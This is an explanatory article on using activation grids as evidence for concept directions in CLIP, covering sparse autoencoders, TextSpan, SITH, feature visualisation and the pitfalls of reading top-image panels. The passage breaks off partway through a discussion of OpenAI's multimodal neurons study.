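# Activation grids as evidence for concept directions in CLIP

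## CLIP, concept directions and activation grids

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches images with captions. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. Given an image and a list of captions, CLIP picks the caption that fits best, so it can sort images into any classes that can be described in words. Larger systems such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder to process images, so CLIP's inner workings affect them too.

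Researchers who study how CLIP works internally often look for directions in its activations that represent concepts such as dogs, snow or handwriting. To support the claim that a direction represents a concept, they commonly show an activation grid, a panel of the images that activate the direction most strongly.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) equals their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

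Training works on batches of pairs. Take a batch of three: a dog on a lawn, a red bus, and a cat on a lawn, each with its caption. There are nine ways to put an image with a caption, and three of them are right. Partway through training the similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a red bus" | "a cat on a lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
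| bus photo | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| cat photo | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The training loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this photo?) and each column as another (which photo belongs to this caption?). It is low when the right answers on the diagonal stand well above the rest. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it out for a batch of $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the vector of its caption:

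$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image $i$, and the right-hand one is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The number $t$, which CLIP learns during training, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. With $t = 10$, CLIP matches the dog photo to its own caption with probability 0.69, but matches the dog caption to its own photo with probability only 0.59, because the cat photo is nearly as similar to that caption. The loss for the whole batch is about 0.35, compared with $\log 3$, or about 1.10, for guessing. The next training step will mostly reduce the similarity between the cat photo and the dog caption, and to do that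 the encoders have to represent some difference between cats and dogs that doesn't depend on the lawn, which is the same in both photos.

CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image's own caption competed against 32,767 others. The loss assumes that all of those others are unrelated to the image, which Zhai and colleagues note is only roughly true. If a batch contains two photos of dogs on lawns, for example, each photo counts as a mismatch for the other's caption, even though that caption may fit it. Zhai and colleagues introduced SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that keeps the two encoders but changes the loss. SigLIP's loss scores each of the nine pairings in the table independently, as a yes-or-no decision about whether the image and caption match.

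### Activation vectors, directions and scores

CLIP's loss doesn't refer explicitly to dogs or lawns, and whatever the model has learned about them is in the numbers that its layers compute. In the versions of CLIP that interpretability researchers usually examine, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds an extra vector called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. A stack of layers (12 in ViT-B-32, one of the smaller versions) then updates all these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the vectors, and then an MLP processes each vector separately. After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the class token by a matrix to get the image vector that it compares with captions.

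An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an image, or for one patch of it. A *direction* is a vector of length 1 in the same space. An image's *score* on a direction is the dot product of the two. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and take the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. An image with activation vector $(2, 1, 2)$ scores

$$0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 + 0\times 2 = 2.0,$$

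and an image with activation vector $(0, 3, 5)$ scores 2.4. The second image ranks higher even though its vector points further away from $d$ (a cosine of 0.41 against 0.67), because the vector is nearly twice as long. A high score can thus come from a good match or from a large activation. When they generated synthetic images for a direction, the researchers behind *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) multiplied the dot product by the cosine to give the angle more weight.

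A *neuron* is a single coordinate of the activation vector, so it is also a direction. The second neuron in the example is $(0, 1, 0)$, and an image's score on it is the second number in the image's activation vector. A *concept direction* is a direction that someone claims stands for a concept a person can name.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that directions are the natural way to represent concepts in a network built mostly from matrix multiplications. If an activation vector is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, then a neuron in the next layer can pick out any one of them in a single step. They say individual coordinates deserve special attention inside the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so encourages features to line up with coordinates. Nothing similar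 happens between layers, where one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to the space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates like those in the MLP.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious place to start looking for concept directions. Some match a concept well, but many do not. A neuron is called *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018) found neurons in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, that respond to a mixture of things such as cats and cars. CLIP also has polysemantic neurons. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, 2024) traced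 how each neuron in an MLP layer affects CLIP's output through the later attention steps. They found that one direction in the space shared by images and captions captures most of that effect, and they broke each neuron's direction down into a short list of texts. The list for one neuron includes stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use one of these for each feature, but this causes some interference, meaning that a feature that is present also produces small scores on the directions of absent features.

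Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced this in very small networks, including one trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false score of about 0.31 on each neighbour. This error is tolerable if neighbouring features rarely occur together. Because the five features share only two neurons, the neurons are polysemantic.

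The evidence for superposition here comes from toy models, and the researchers who presented it say it is very unclear how far it carries over to real networks. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each calling for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\log 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.7. Training will therefore favor the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Their argument concerns cross-entropy losses in language models, but it may also apply to CLIP, whose loss is of the same type. The two ideas also have different histories. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment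 Forum post, recounts that the modern discussion of polysemantic neurons grew out of what people saw when they looked inside networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that match no neuron, someone has to find those directions. The most popular tool at present is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Writing $h$ for the activation vector, a basic SAE first encodes it and then decodes the result:

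$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b$, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives one activation $f_i$ for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds the results to get $\hat h$, an approximation of the original vector. An *SAE feature* is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation on each image.

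Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Bricken and colleagues hold every $d_i$ at length 1. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Ideally, a photo of a dog on a lawn would come out as something like $b + 4.1\,d_{\text{dog}} + 2.7\,d_{\text{grass}}$, with thousands of other entries at zero. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because no term in it measures whether a person can name the entries.

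The dictionary is usually larger than the space it describes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers CLIP dictionaries with 1 to 64 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. Its SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping about 20 activations per input and setting the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

The encoder has its own weights, so a feature's activation $f_i$ on an image is not the same as the image's score on the direction $d_i$. The two can rank images differently, which matters when making grids.

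### Two meanings of "activation grid"

To make an activation grid, a researcher scores a large collection of images on one direction and lays out the highest-scoring ones, often nine or sixteen, side by side. The 2025 SAE paper opens with two such grids, one for a CLIP neuron whose top images range from cellphones to rulers and one for an SAE feature whose top images are much less varied.

The name "activation grid" has an older meaning. Olah and colleagues pictured a layer's response to a single image as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and one for the neurons. They took the activation vector at each position and generated a synthetic image to show what the layer detected there. The result is a *spatial activation grid*, a mosaic with one tile per position, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses "activation grid" in this sense. From here on,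 "activation grid" means a panel of top-scoring images, which covers many inputs for one direction rather than everything a layer detects in one image.

### Four claims a grid may have to support

Suppose someone finds a direction in CLIP whose top nine images all show dogs on grass, and calls it the "dog on grass" direction. That label can stand for any of four claims, which need different evidence.

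The weakest claim is that the direction is *coherent*, meaning that its top images share something. The nine photos are almost enough to show this. But coherence can mean very little. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) shows the highest-scoring images for directions in CLIP's output space that the paper classes as noise. Most of these images are the same placeholder that websites display when a picture is unavailable.

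A direction for dogs on grass is *selective* if it responds to little else. The nine top-scoring images cannot establish this, because images further down the ranking may include sheep, golf courses and green sofas, all with respectable scores. In that case the direction is coherent but not selective. Bricken and colleagues showed how much selectivity can depend on the level of activation, using an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script in a small language model. When the feature was strongly active, 98% of the text fragments were Arabic, compared with 25% when it was barely active. They also distinguish selectivity from sensitivity, which is whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. Their Arabic feature misses some cases that other features respond to.

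Even if the direction passes this test, with high scores going to dogs on grass and almost nothing else, that doesn't show the direction is *learned*, that is, due to CLIP's training. Photos of dogs on grass tend to have a green background and a brownish shape near the middle. A copy of CLIP with random weights would preserve much of that colour and layout, so a direction in the untrained copy might separate the same photos about as well, and the selectivity would then come from the pictures rather than the training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives this worry some support, reporting that several common measures of SAE quality do not always clearly separate a trained language model from a randomly initialised one. The direction can also be compared with directions drawn at random inside the trained model.

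Finally, the direction may be *used*, meaning that CLIP's output depends on it. Training could produce a "dog on grass" direction that barely affects later layers. Erasing it would then leave CLIP matching the same photos with the same captions. An SAE can't rule this out because it learns from activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could in theory reflect structure in the data that is irrelevant to what the network does. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) forced 12,000 SAE features in a late layer of CLIP to high values one at a time, and 1,322 of them shifted CLIP's choice of words strongly enough to pass their threshold. The other features may still do something, perhaps only in combination. Removal tests are also hard to interpret because, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out, many CLIP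 neurons encode the same concept, so the others make up for the loss of one.

Each of these claims can hold while the next one fails, but a later claim can also hold without an earlier one. For example, a model can use a direction that is not selective. Joseph and colleagues allow for a feature that pushes CLIP equally towards "carrot" and "organization". *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines, divides the claims differently. It describes showing that strong firing reliably indicates a curve as fairly easy. It treats as more contentious the claims that a neuron responds to the curve itself rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, that it responds to many kinds of curve, and that it has no second function.

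## Choosing a direction and making its grid

An activation grid starts with a direction, and what the grid shows depends on whether the researcher chose the concept before or after finding it. If the researcher sets out to find dogs and computes a direction for them, a grid full of dogs mainly shows that the computation worked. Other directions come out of the model without a name, and the researcher names them after looking at the top images. A clear theme is then more surprising, but the name is a guess based on the same few images that are supposed to support it.

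### Where directions come from

The simplest choice is a neuron, because there is no direction to compute. The model supplies it, and the researcher names it afterwards.

Unlike most vision models, CLIP places text and image vectors in a shared space, so the text vector for any phrase can also serve as a direction. Researchers usually put the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of a [phrase]", encode each version and average the results. The researcher chooses the concept, and the grid contains the images that CLIP would rank highest for the phrase. The grid can show whether CLIP matches the phrase to sensible images, but not how any earlier layer represents the concept.

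In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues extend the shortcut to vision models trained without text. They pass ImageNet's training images through both the other model and CLIP, then train a single linear layer to predict CLIP's vector for an image from the other model's vector. They can then map the other model's vector for any image into CLIP's space and compare it with CLIP's vector for any phrase. Mapping from CLIP's space to the other model's worked less well. For the phrase "red food", the method picked out ImageNet's American lobster class, and the photos in that class least similar to the phrase showed uncooked lobsters.

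A *concept activation vector* (CAV) needs labelled examples instead of a phrase. The researcher collects images with and without the concept, records their activation vectors at some layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weight vector is the CAV. This works at any layer of any model, but the classifier will use whatever separates the two sets, including grass if most of the dog photos are outdoors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary classifier CAVs with CAVs based on segmentation labels, which mark the part of an image that shows the object. Synthetic images made to match the classifier CAVs had more water around boats, more road around cars and more grass or hay around horses than those made to match the segmentation CAVs.

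Nobody chooses an SAE feature's concept in advance, and the researcher names the dictionary entries later. But the researcher does choose the dictionary size, the sparsity and the training images, and these affect which features appear. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on similar datasets produced entirely different dictionaries. A good grid for one feature may therefore depend on the particular SAE as well as on CLIP.

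### TextSpan and SITH

Two methods look for directions in CLIP's attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Every layer of the image encoder adds its output to a running total, so CLIP's image vector is a sum of the layers' contributions. Each attention layer's contribution is in turn a sum of contributions from its heads. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) measured which contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Among the attention layers, only the last four made a large difference. These measurements leave out any effect a layer has by changing the input to later layers.

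Their algorithm, TextSpan, then describes each of these late heads with a list of texts. It takes the head's contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ for $K$ images, which lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, and a large pool of candidate descriptions. It works as follows:

1. Compute the dot product of every description's vector with every $c_k$, and pick the description whose dot products vary most from image to image. Call its vector $r$.
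2. Remove the part along $r$ from every contribution, replacing $c_k$ with $c_k-\frac{c_k\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$, and do the same to the remaining descriptions.
3. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The second step makes each new description account for variation that the earlier ones missed. For one head in ViT-L, the list begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. For another, it consists of places such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro. To make a grid, Gandelsman and colleagues take a head's top description and show the four images whose contributions from that head have the largest dot product with that description.

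The concept comes partly from the model and partly from the researchers. The head's behavior determines which descriptions are selected from a pool of 3,498 sentences. ChatGPT wrote these sentences, and the researchers asked it for more of certain kinds, such as colors, after noticing patterns in the first results. The selected descriptions capture much of what the heads contribute. With 60 descriptions per head and everything outside the last four attention layers replaced by averages, CLIP classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. But some heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not correspond to any coherent property, that the pool may lack the right description, or that several heads may make sense only together.

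SITH, the method that Gentile and colleagues introduced in 2026, finds its directions without using any images. Each head has a matrix $W$ that determines what information it passes on, while the attention weights determine between which positions. SITH factorises this matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each term, the head measures how much of $u_i$ is in its input, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $v_i$ to its output. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs, so the last four layers, with 16 heads each, contain 4,096.

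These directions come entirely from the model's weights, but the names come from a list of phrases, in this case the ConceptNet database. Taking the phrase nearest to $v_i$ can mislead. If the vector stands for a red apple and the list has only "red" and "apple", half the meaning is lost. SITH therefore approximates each vector by a weighted sum of a few phrases, choosing them one at a time. The next phrase is the one with the highest value of

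$$r\cdot g + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} g\cdot g_j,$$

where $g$ is the candidate's text vector, $r$ is the part of $v_i$ not yet explained, and $S$ is the set of phrases already chosen. The left-hand term rewards accuracy and the right-hand term rewards similarity to the earlier choices. One vector came out as "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". That list is impressively consistent, but the formula favors consistent lists, so the consistency is weak evidence that the vector itself stands for one thing. Better evidence comes from the images. Gentile and colleagues retrieved the three best matches for each vector from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images, and a vision-language model gave consistently high ratings to the agreement between images and phrases.

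Both methods have also helped change CLIP's behavior. In the Waterbirds test, which puts birds in front of mismatched backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images was 47.9%. Removing the heads that TextSpan linked to backgrounds raised this accuracy to 68.0%, and removing only the relevant singular vectors raised it to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random singular vectors lowered it to 45.1%.

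### Reading a concept and writing it

SITH has two vectors for each operation because the best vector for detecting a concept isn't necessarily the one that the model adds when the concept is present. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, set out the difference with a simple model of an activation vector:

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

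Here $s$ is the vector that encodes the concept, $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $\beta d$ is unrelated content. To read $\alpha$ from $x$ with a dot product, we need a vector $w$ perpendicular to $d$, so that the unrelated content drops out. $w$ can be $s$ only if $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular.

Suppose the concept is "dog", with $s=(1,0)$, and the unrelated content is grass, with $d=(0.6,0.8)$. The vector $w=(0.8,-0.6)$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $d$. Here are three invented photos:

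| Photo | Dog ($\alpha$) | Grass ($\beta$) | Activation vector | Score on $s$ | Score on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | 2 | 2 | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| dog indoors | 2 | 0 | (2.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| empty lawn | 0 | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 2.4 | 0.0 |

A grid made with $s$ would rank the empty lawn above the indoor dog, even though $s$ is the vector that the model uses to write "dog". A grid made with $w$ ranks them correctly. But $s$ is better for editing the activations, because adding it adds one unit of dog and nothing else, whereas adding $w$ adds 1.25 units of dog and removes 0.75 units of grass.

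An ordinary CAV approximates a reading vector, because training pushes the classifier to ignore whatever doesn't help separate the two sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that this makes it unsuitable for modelling the concept's own direction, and proposes pattern-based CAVs instead. One way to get a pattern-based CAV is to subtract the average activation vector of the images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, this gives a multiple of $s$ if grass is equally common in both sets. If the dog photos averaged 3 units of grass and the others 1, the result would lean 27 degrees away from $s$, towards grass.

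Doumanoglou and colleagues try to find both vectors without labels. Their method groups activation vectors by direction and learns a linear detector for each group, which gives the reading vector. It then estimates the writing vector from how the activations change as the detector's output $z$ rises:

$$\hat s = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{var}(z)}$$

They compute this only over patches where the concept is present, because concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", would otherwise distort the estimate. The method recovered the correct pairs on synthetic data with known answers.

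In an SAE, the encoder's weights read a feature from the activation vector, and the decoder's direction writes it back. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the opposite names because they name the vectors after what they do to the concept. Their "encoding direction" writes the concept and their "decoding direction" reads it. The safest way to make a grid for an SAE feature is to rank images by the feature's activation, which is computed with the encoder. The decoder direction is for interventions. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) multiply a feature's activation on an image patch by a factor $\gamma$ by adding $(\gamma-1)$ times that activation times the decoder direction to the original activation vector. They keep the original vector instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction because reconstruction errors would mix with the effect they want to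 observe.

SITH's published explanations concern the writing vectors $v_i$, since these directly affect CLIP's output. Ranking images by similarity to $v_i$ finds images whose vectors resemble what the head writes, but it doesn't show that those images caused the head to write it. That also depends on $u_i$ and the attention weights.

### From direction to grid

Once there is a direction, scoring the images and laying out the top ones is quick. Most of the trouble is in the details.

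**The image set.** A grid can only show what the collection contains. If a direction responds to handwriting but the collection has none, the grid may fill with printed menus and suggest a direction for menus. A larger collection may also make the same direction look purer, because the grid shows a smaller top fraction of the images, and features can be more selective when they are strongly active, as Bricken and colleagues found for their Arabic feature. Nine images are the top 0.018% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but less than the top 0.0001% of CC12M. Near-duplicates are worth removing first, because one popular web image, such as the placeholder in the grids of CLIP's noise directions, can otherwise take up most of the grid.

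A direction belongs to the layer it was computed in, and the same concept may have no separate direction in other layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives an example from GoogLeNet, where sand and water are distinct in a middle layer but appear fused in a later one. A grid for "sand" in the later layer would probably show many beaches.

**Whole image or patch.** With a vision transformer, one can score an image by its class token, its highest-scoring patch, or the average over its patches. ViT-B-32 divides a standard 224-pixel image into 49 patches. Suppose an image of a small object scores 9 on one patch and 0 on the rest, and an image of a uniform texture scores 1 on every patch. Ranking by the highest patch puts the object first, 9 to 1, but ranking by the average puts the texture first, 1 to 0.18. When patches determine the ranking, the grid should mark them.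 *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of features in CLIP and two other vision transformers, reports that features became much easier to interpret when people saw the most activated patch and its class as well as the whole image. One of its features, in the first layer of a vision transformer, detects L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a patch, which nobody could work out from whole images.

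Activation vectors often share a large common component, which researchers may remove by subtracting the average vector (centring). If images are ranked by dot product, centring can't change the grid, because every image's score shifts by the same amount. It can change a ranking by cosine similarity. Take the direction $(1,0)$, an average vector of $(0,10)$, and two images with vectors $(1,10)$ and $(2,14)$. Their cosines are 0.10 and 0.14, so the second image ranks higher. After centring, the vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(2,4)$ and the cosines are 1.00 and 0.45, so the first image ranks higher. Centring can also change which scores are negative.

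Ranking images by dot product favors those with large activations, while ranking by cosine ignores activation size. Some grids rank classes first. Moayeri and colleagues, for example, rank ImageNet's classes by their average similarity to a phrase, then show the most and least similar images within the top classes. This makes it easy to see what varies within a class, but it hides any high-scoring image whose class has a low average.

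**The number of images.** Published grids are often small. SITH shows three images per direction, and TextSpan shows four. Suppose one in five of a direction's high-scoring images is unrelated to the rest, and these are scattered randomly through the top of the ranking. A grid of four would include none of them 41% of the time, compared with 13% for a grid of nine and 3% for a grid of sixteen. Leaving images out has a similar effect. A figure in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) shows, for each feature from a CLIP-trained model, seven of the ten ImageNet images that activate it most. The reason may be harmless, such as the layout, but a reader can't check whether the other three fit the theme.

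**The rest of the ranking.** Images from lower in the ranking show where the direction stops responding. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes being able to look across the whole range of activations as a big advantage of using real images. One practical way to cover that range is to add a few random images from around the 99th, 90th and 50th percentiles, and a few from the bottom. For a neuron, a text direction or a CAV, the bottom images have the most negative scores and may share a theme of their own. Checking the bottom matters most for SITH's singular vectors, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the head's matrix unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine which end is the top. An SAE feature with a ReLU has no negative scores, so its lowest-scoring images are those where it is inactive.

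Gu and colleagues measured how much the low-scoring images help. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about an SAE feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed sharply on that feature, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP:

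| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 61.0% | 63.1% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Top and low-scoring images | 67.9% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 73.5% |

On the two bird datasets, top images alone did only 11 to 13 points better than guessing, and adding low-scoring images gained nearly 7 more points. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the classes differ more and top images may already be enough to identify many features. The test covered 1,000 features per benchmark, each active on at most 0.1% of images, so the results may not apply to features active on more images.

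### Images made by optimisation

Instead of searching for images that score highly, one can make them. This is the other form of feature visualisation. The computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. The aim is to find

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\big(d\cdot h(x)-\lambda R(x)\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The attraction is that optimisation can separate what causes a high score from what merely accompanies it. If a direction responds to dogs, and dogs in the dataset usually stand on grass, a grid will be full of grass, but an optimised image has no need to include any.

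Without the penalty, the result is usually an image of fine, high-frequency patterns that scores very well but shows nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. It sorts the usual remedies into three families. The first penalizes high frequencies, for example by discouraging differences between neighboring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. The second shifts, rotates or scales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can score well. The third uses a separate model trained to produce realistic images, which makes it hard to tell what came from the model under study and what came from the image generator. *SALVE* (2025) combines the first two for SAE features, penalizing large pixel values and differences between neighboring pixels, and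 applying random transformations.

A single optimized image can still mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimized image looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. The real images were a useful check because rewarding variety can also add unrelated objects.

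Older methods of this kind work poorly on large modern networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the images made for a vision transformer had far more energy in high frequencies than natural photos do. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The paper's method, MACO, prevents the excess by fixing each magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimising only the phases, which matter more for how people recognise objects. It needs no penalty term and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

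Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps people predict a model's behavior. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photo with different parts covered and asked which would more strongly activate a unit in a network's output layer. People who had first seen MACO's visualisations of the unit did significantly better than those who had seen the older method's, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen none. Removing MACO's cropping and noise made the images less natural but more than doubled the activations, so a natural-looking image is not the one that activates the direction most. Fel and colleagues note that revealing some features may require images that depart from natural statistics.

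*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in the network's layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the score. It also weights activations by how much they contribute to the target, so that grass in the background of bird photos counts for little when the target is a beak. The method works for directions as well as single neurons. The results look much better. For one vision transformer, CLIP could identify the intended class in 56% of VITAL's images, compared with 18% of MACO's and 66% of real photos. But for a neuron inside the network, the reference images are crops that activate it strongly, so VITAL starts from much the same evidence as an activation grid. If the top images are misleading, VITAL's image may be too, so agreement between the grid and VITAL's image shouldn't count as independent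 support.

Feature visualisation has been hard to apply to CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, OpenAI's study of CLIP's neurons, examines models built on an older design, the ResNet. It concentrates on a mid-sized model and reports difficulty in getting feature visualisation to work on the largest ones, for reasons that remain unclear. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* did produce informative images for a CLIP-trained vision transformer, but while optimisation worked in the MLP layers, it failed on the keys, queries and values, the smaller vectors that the attention step uses. Görgün and colleagues leave CLIP's vision transformers to future work. A meaningless optimised image for a CLIP direction is therefore weak evidence against the direction, because the method may be at fault.

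Gu and colleagues start from a real image instead of noise. They raise or lower one SAE feature in the image's patch vectors, then turn the result back into an image with a separately trained decoder. Comparing the versions can show, for example, whether a feature responds to the presence of a pattern or to its density, when the top images for both look the same. In the test described above, adding these reconstructions to the top and low-scoring images raised accuracy for SigLIP 2 on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. However, the decoder has learned what images look like, so some of what appears in the reconstructions may come from the decoder.

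### Spatial activation grids and activation atlases

The older kind of activation grid, which shows what a layer detects at each position in one image, is also made from optimised images. Lucid, a software library for visualising neural networks, comes with a notebook called *Activation Grids* that builds one for a photo of a dog and a cat. The notebook runs the photo through GoogLeNet up to a middle layer, which gives 196 activation vectors in a 14-by-14 arrangement. For each vector, it optimises a small image to score highly in that vector's direction, then places the image at the vector's position in the grid.

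If the notebook optimises each tile separately, neighbouring tiles can clash, with one dog's snout facing left and the next facing right. An improved version uses non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the 196 vectors as mixtures of six groups. Each tile is the sum of its own image and a blend of six shared images, weighted by how strongly its vector belongs to each group. Positions with similar vectors therefore tend to get similar pictures, although each tile's own image still lets it form any picture. Because large grids can exhaust the computer's memory, the notebook optimises only 64 randomly chosen tiles at each step.

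Such a mosaic is thus smooth partly because of how the software builds it. The tiles also show only the direction of each activation vector, so a weak response and a strong one in the same direction would look alike. To distinguish them, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* scales each tile's area by the vector's length.

An activation atlas extends this from one image to a million. The original atlas used the activation vector from one random position in each of a million ImageNet photos. The UMAP algorithm arranged these vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The map was then divided into cells, and an image was optimised for the average vector in each cell. The result shows which combinations of neurons commonly occur and what lies near them. On the map for one GoogLeNet layer, animal heads shade into fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground and water.

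Unlike an ordinary activation grid, an atlas shows what surrounds a concept. Someone who believes they have found a direction for sand could use one to see whether sand has a region of its own or is always mixed with water. But averaging can hide differences within a cell, and the atlas shows only what is in the chosen photos. Its smooth paths, such as the one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, exist in the flattened layout, and it isn't known what they correspond to in the original space.

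## Reading a grid by eye, and how it misleads

Most labels for CLIP's neurons and SAE features began with someone looking at a grid and recognising a theme. Two studies of CLIP that relied heavily on this method show both how much a person can find by looking at grids and the limits of doing so.

### Two studies that relied on inspection

In March 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models. For each neuron, the researchers looked at the real images that activated it most, at optimised images, and at the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. Two of them noticed the best-known example, neuron 244 of RN50x4 (a mid-sized ResNet version of CLIP), while looking through top images. It responds to photos of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to a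 picture of the word "spider". For comparison, they showed a neuron in GoogLeNet that detects people's faces but barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

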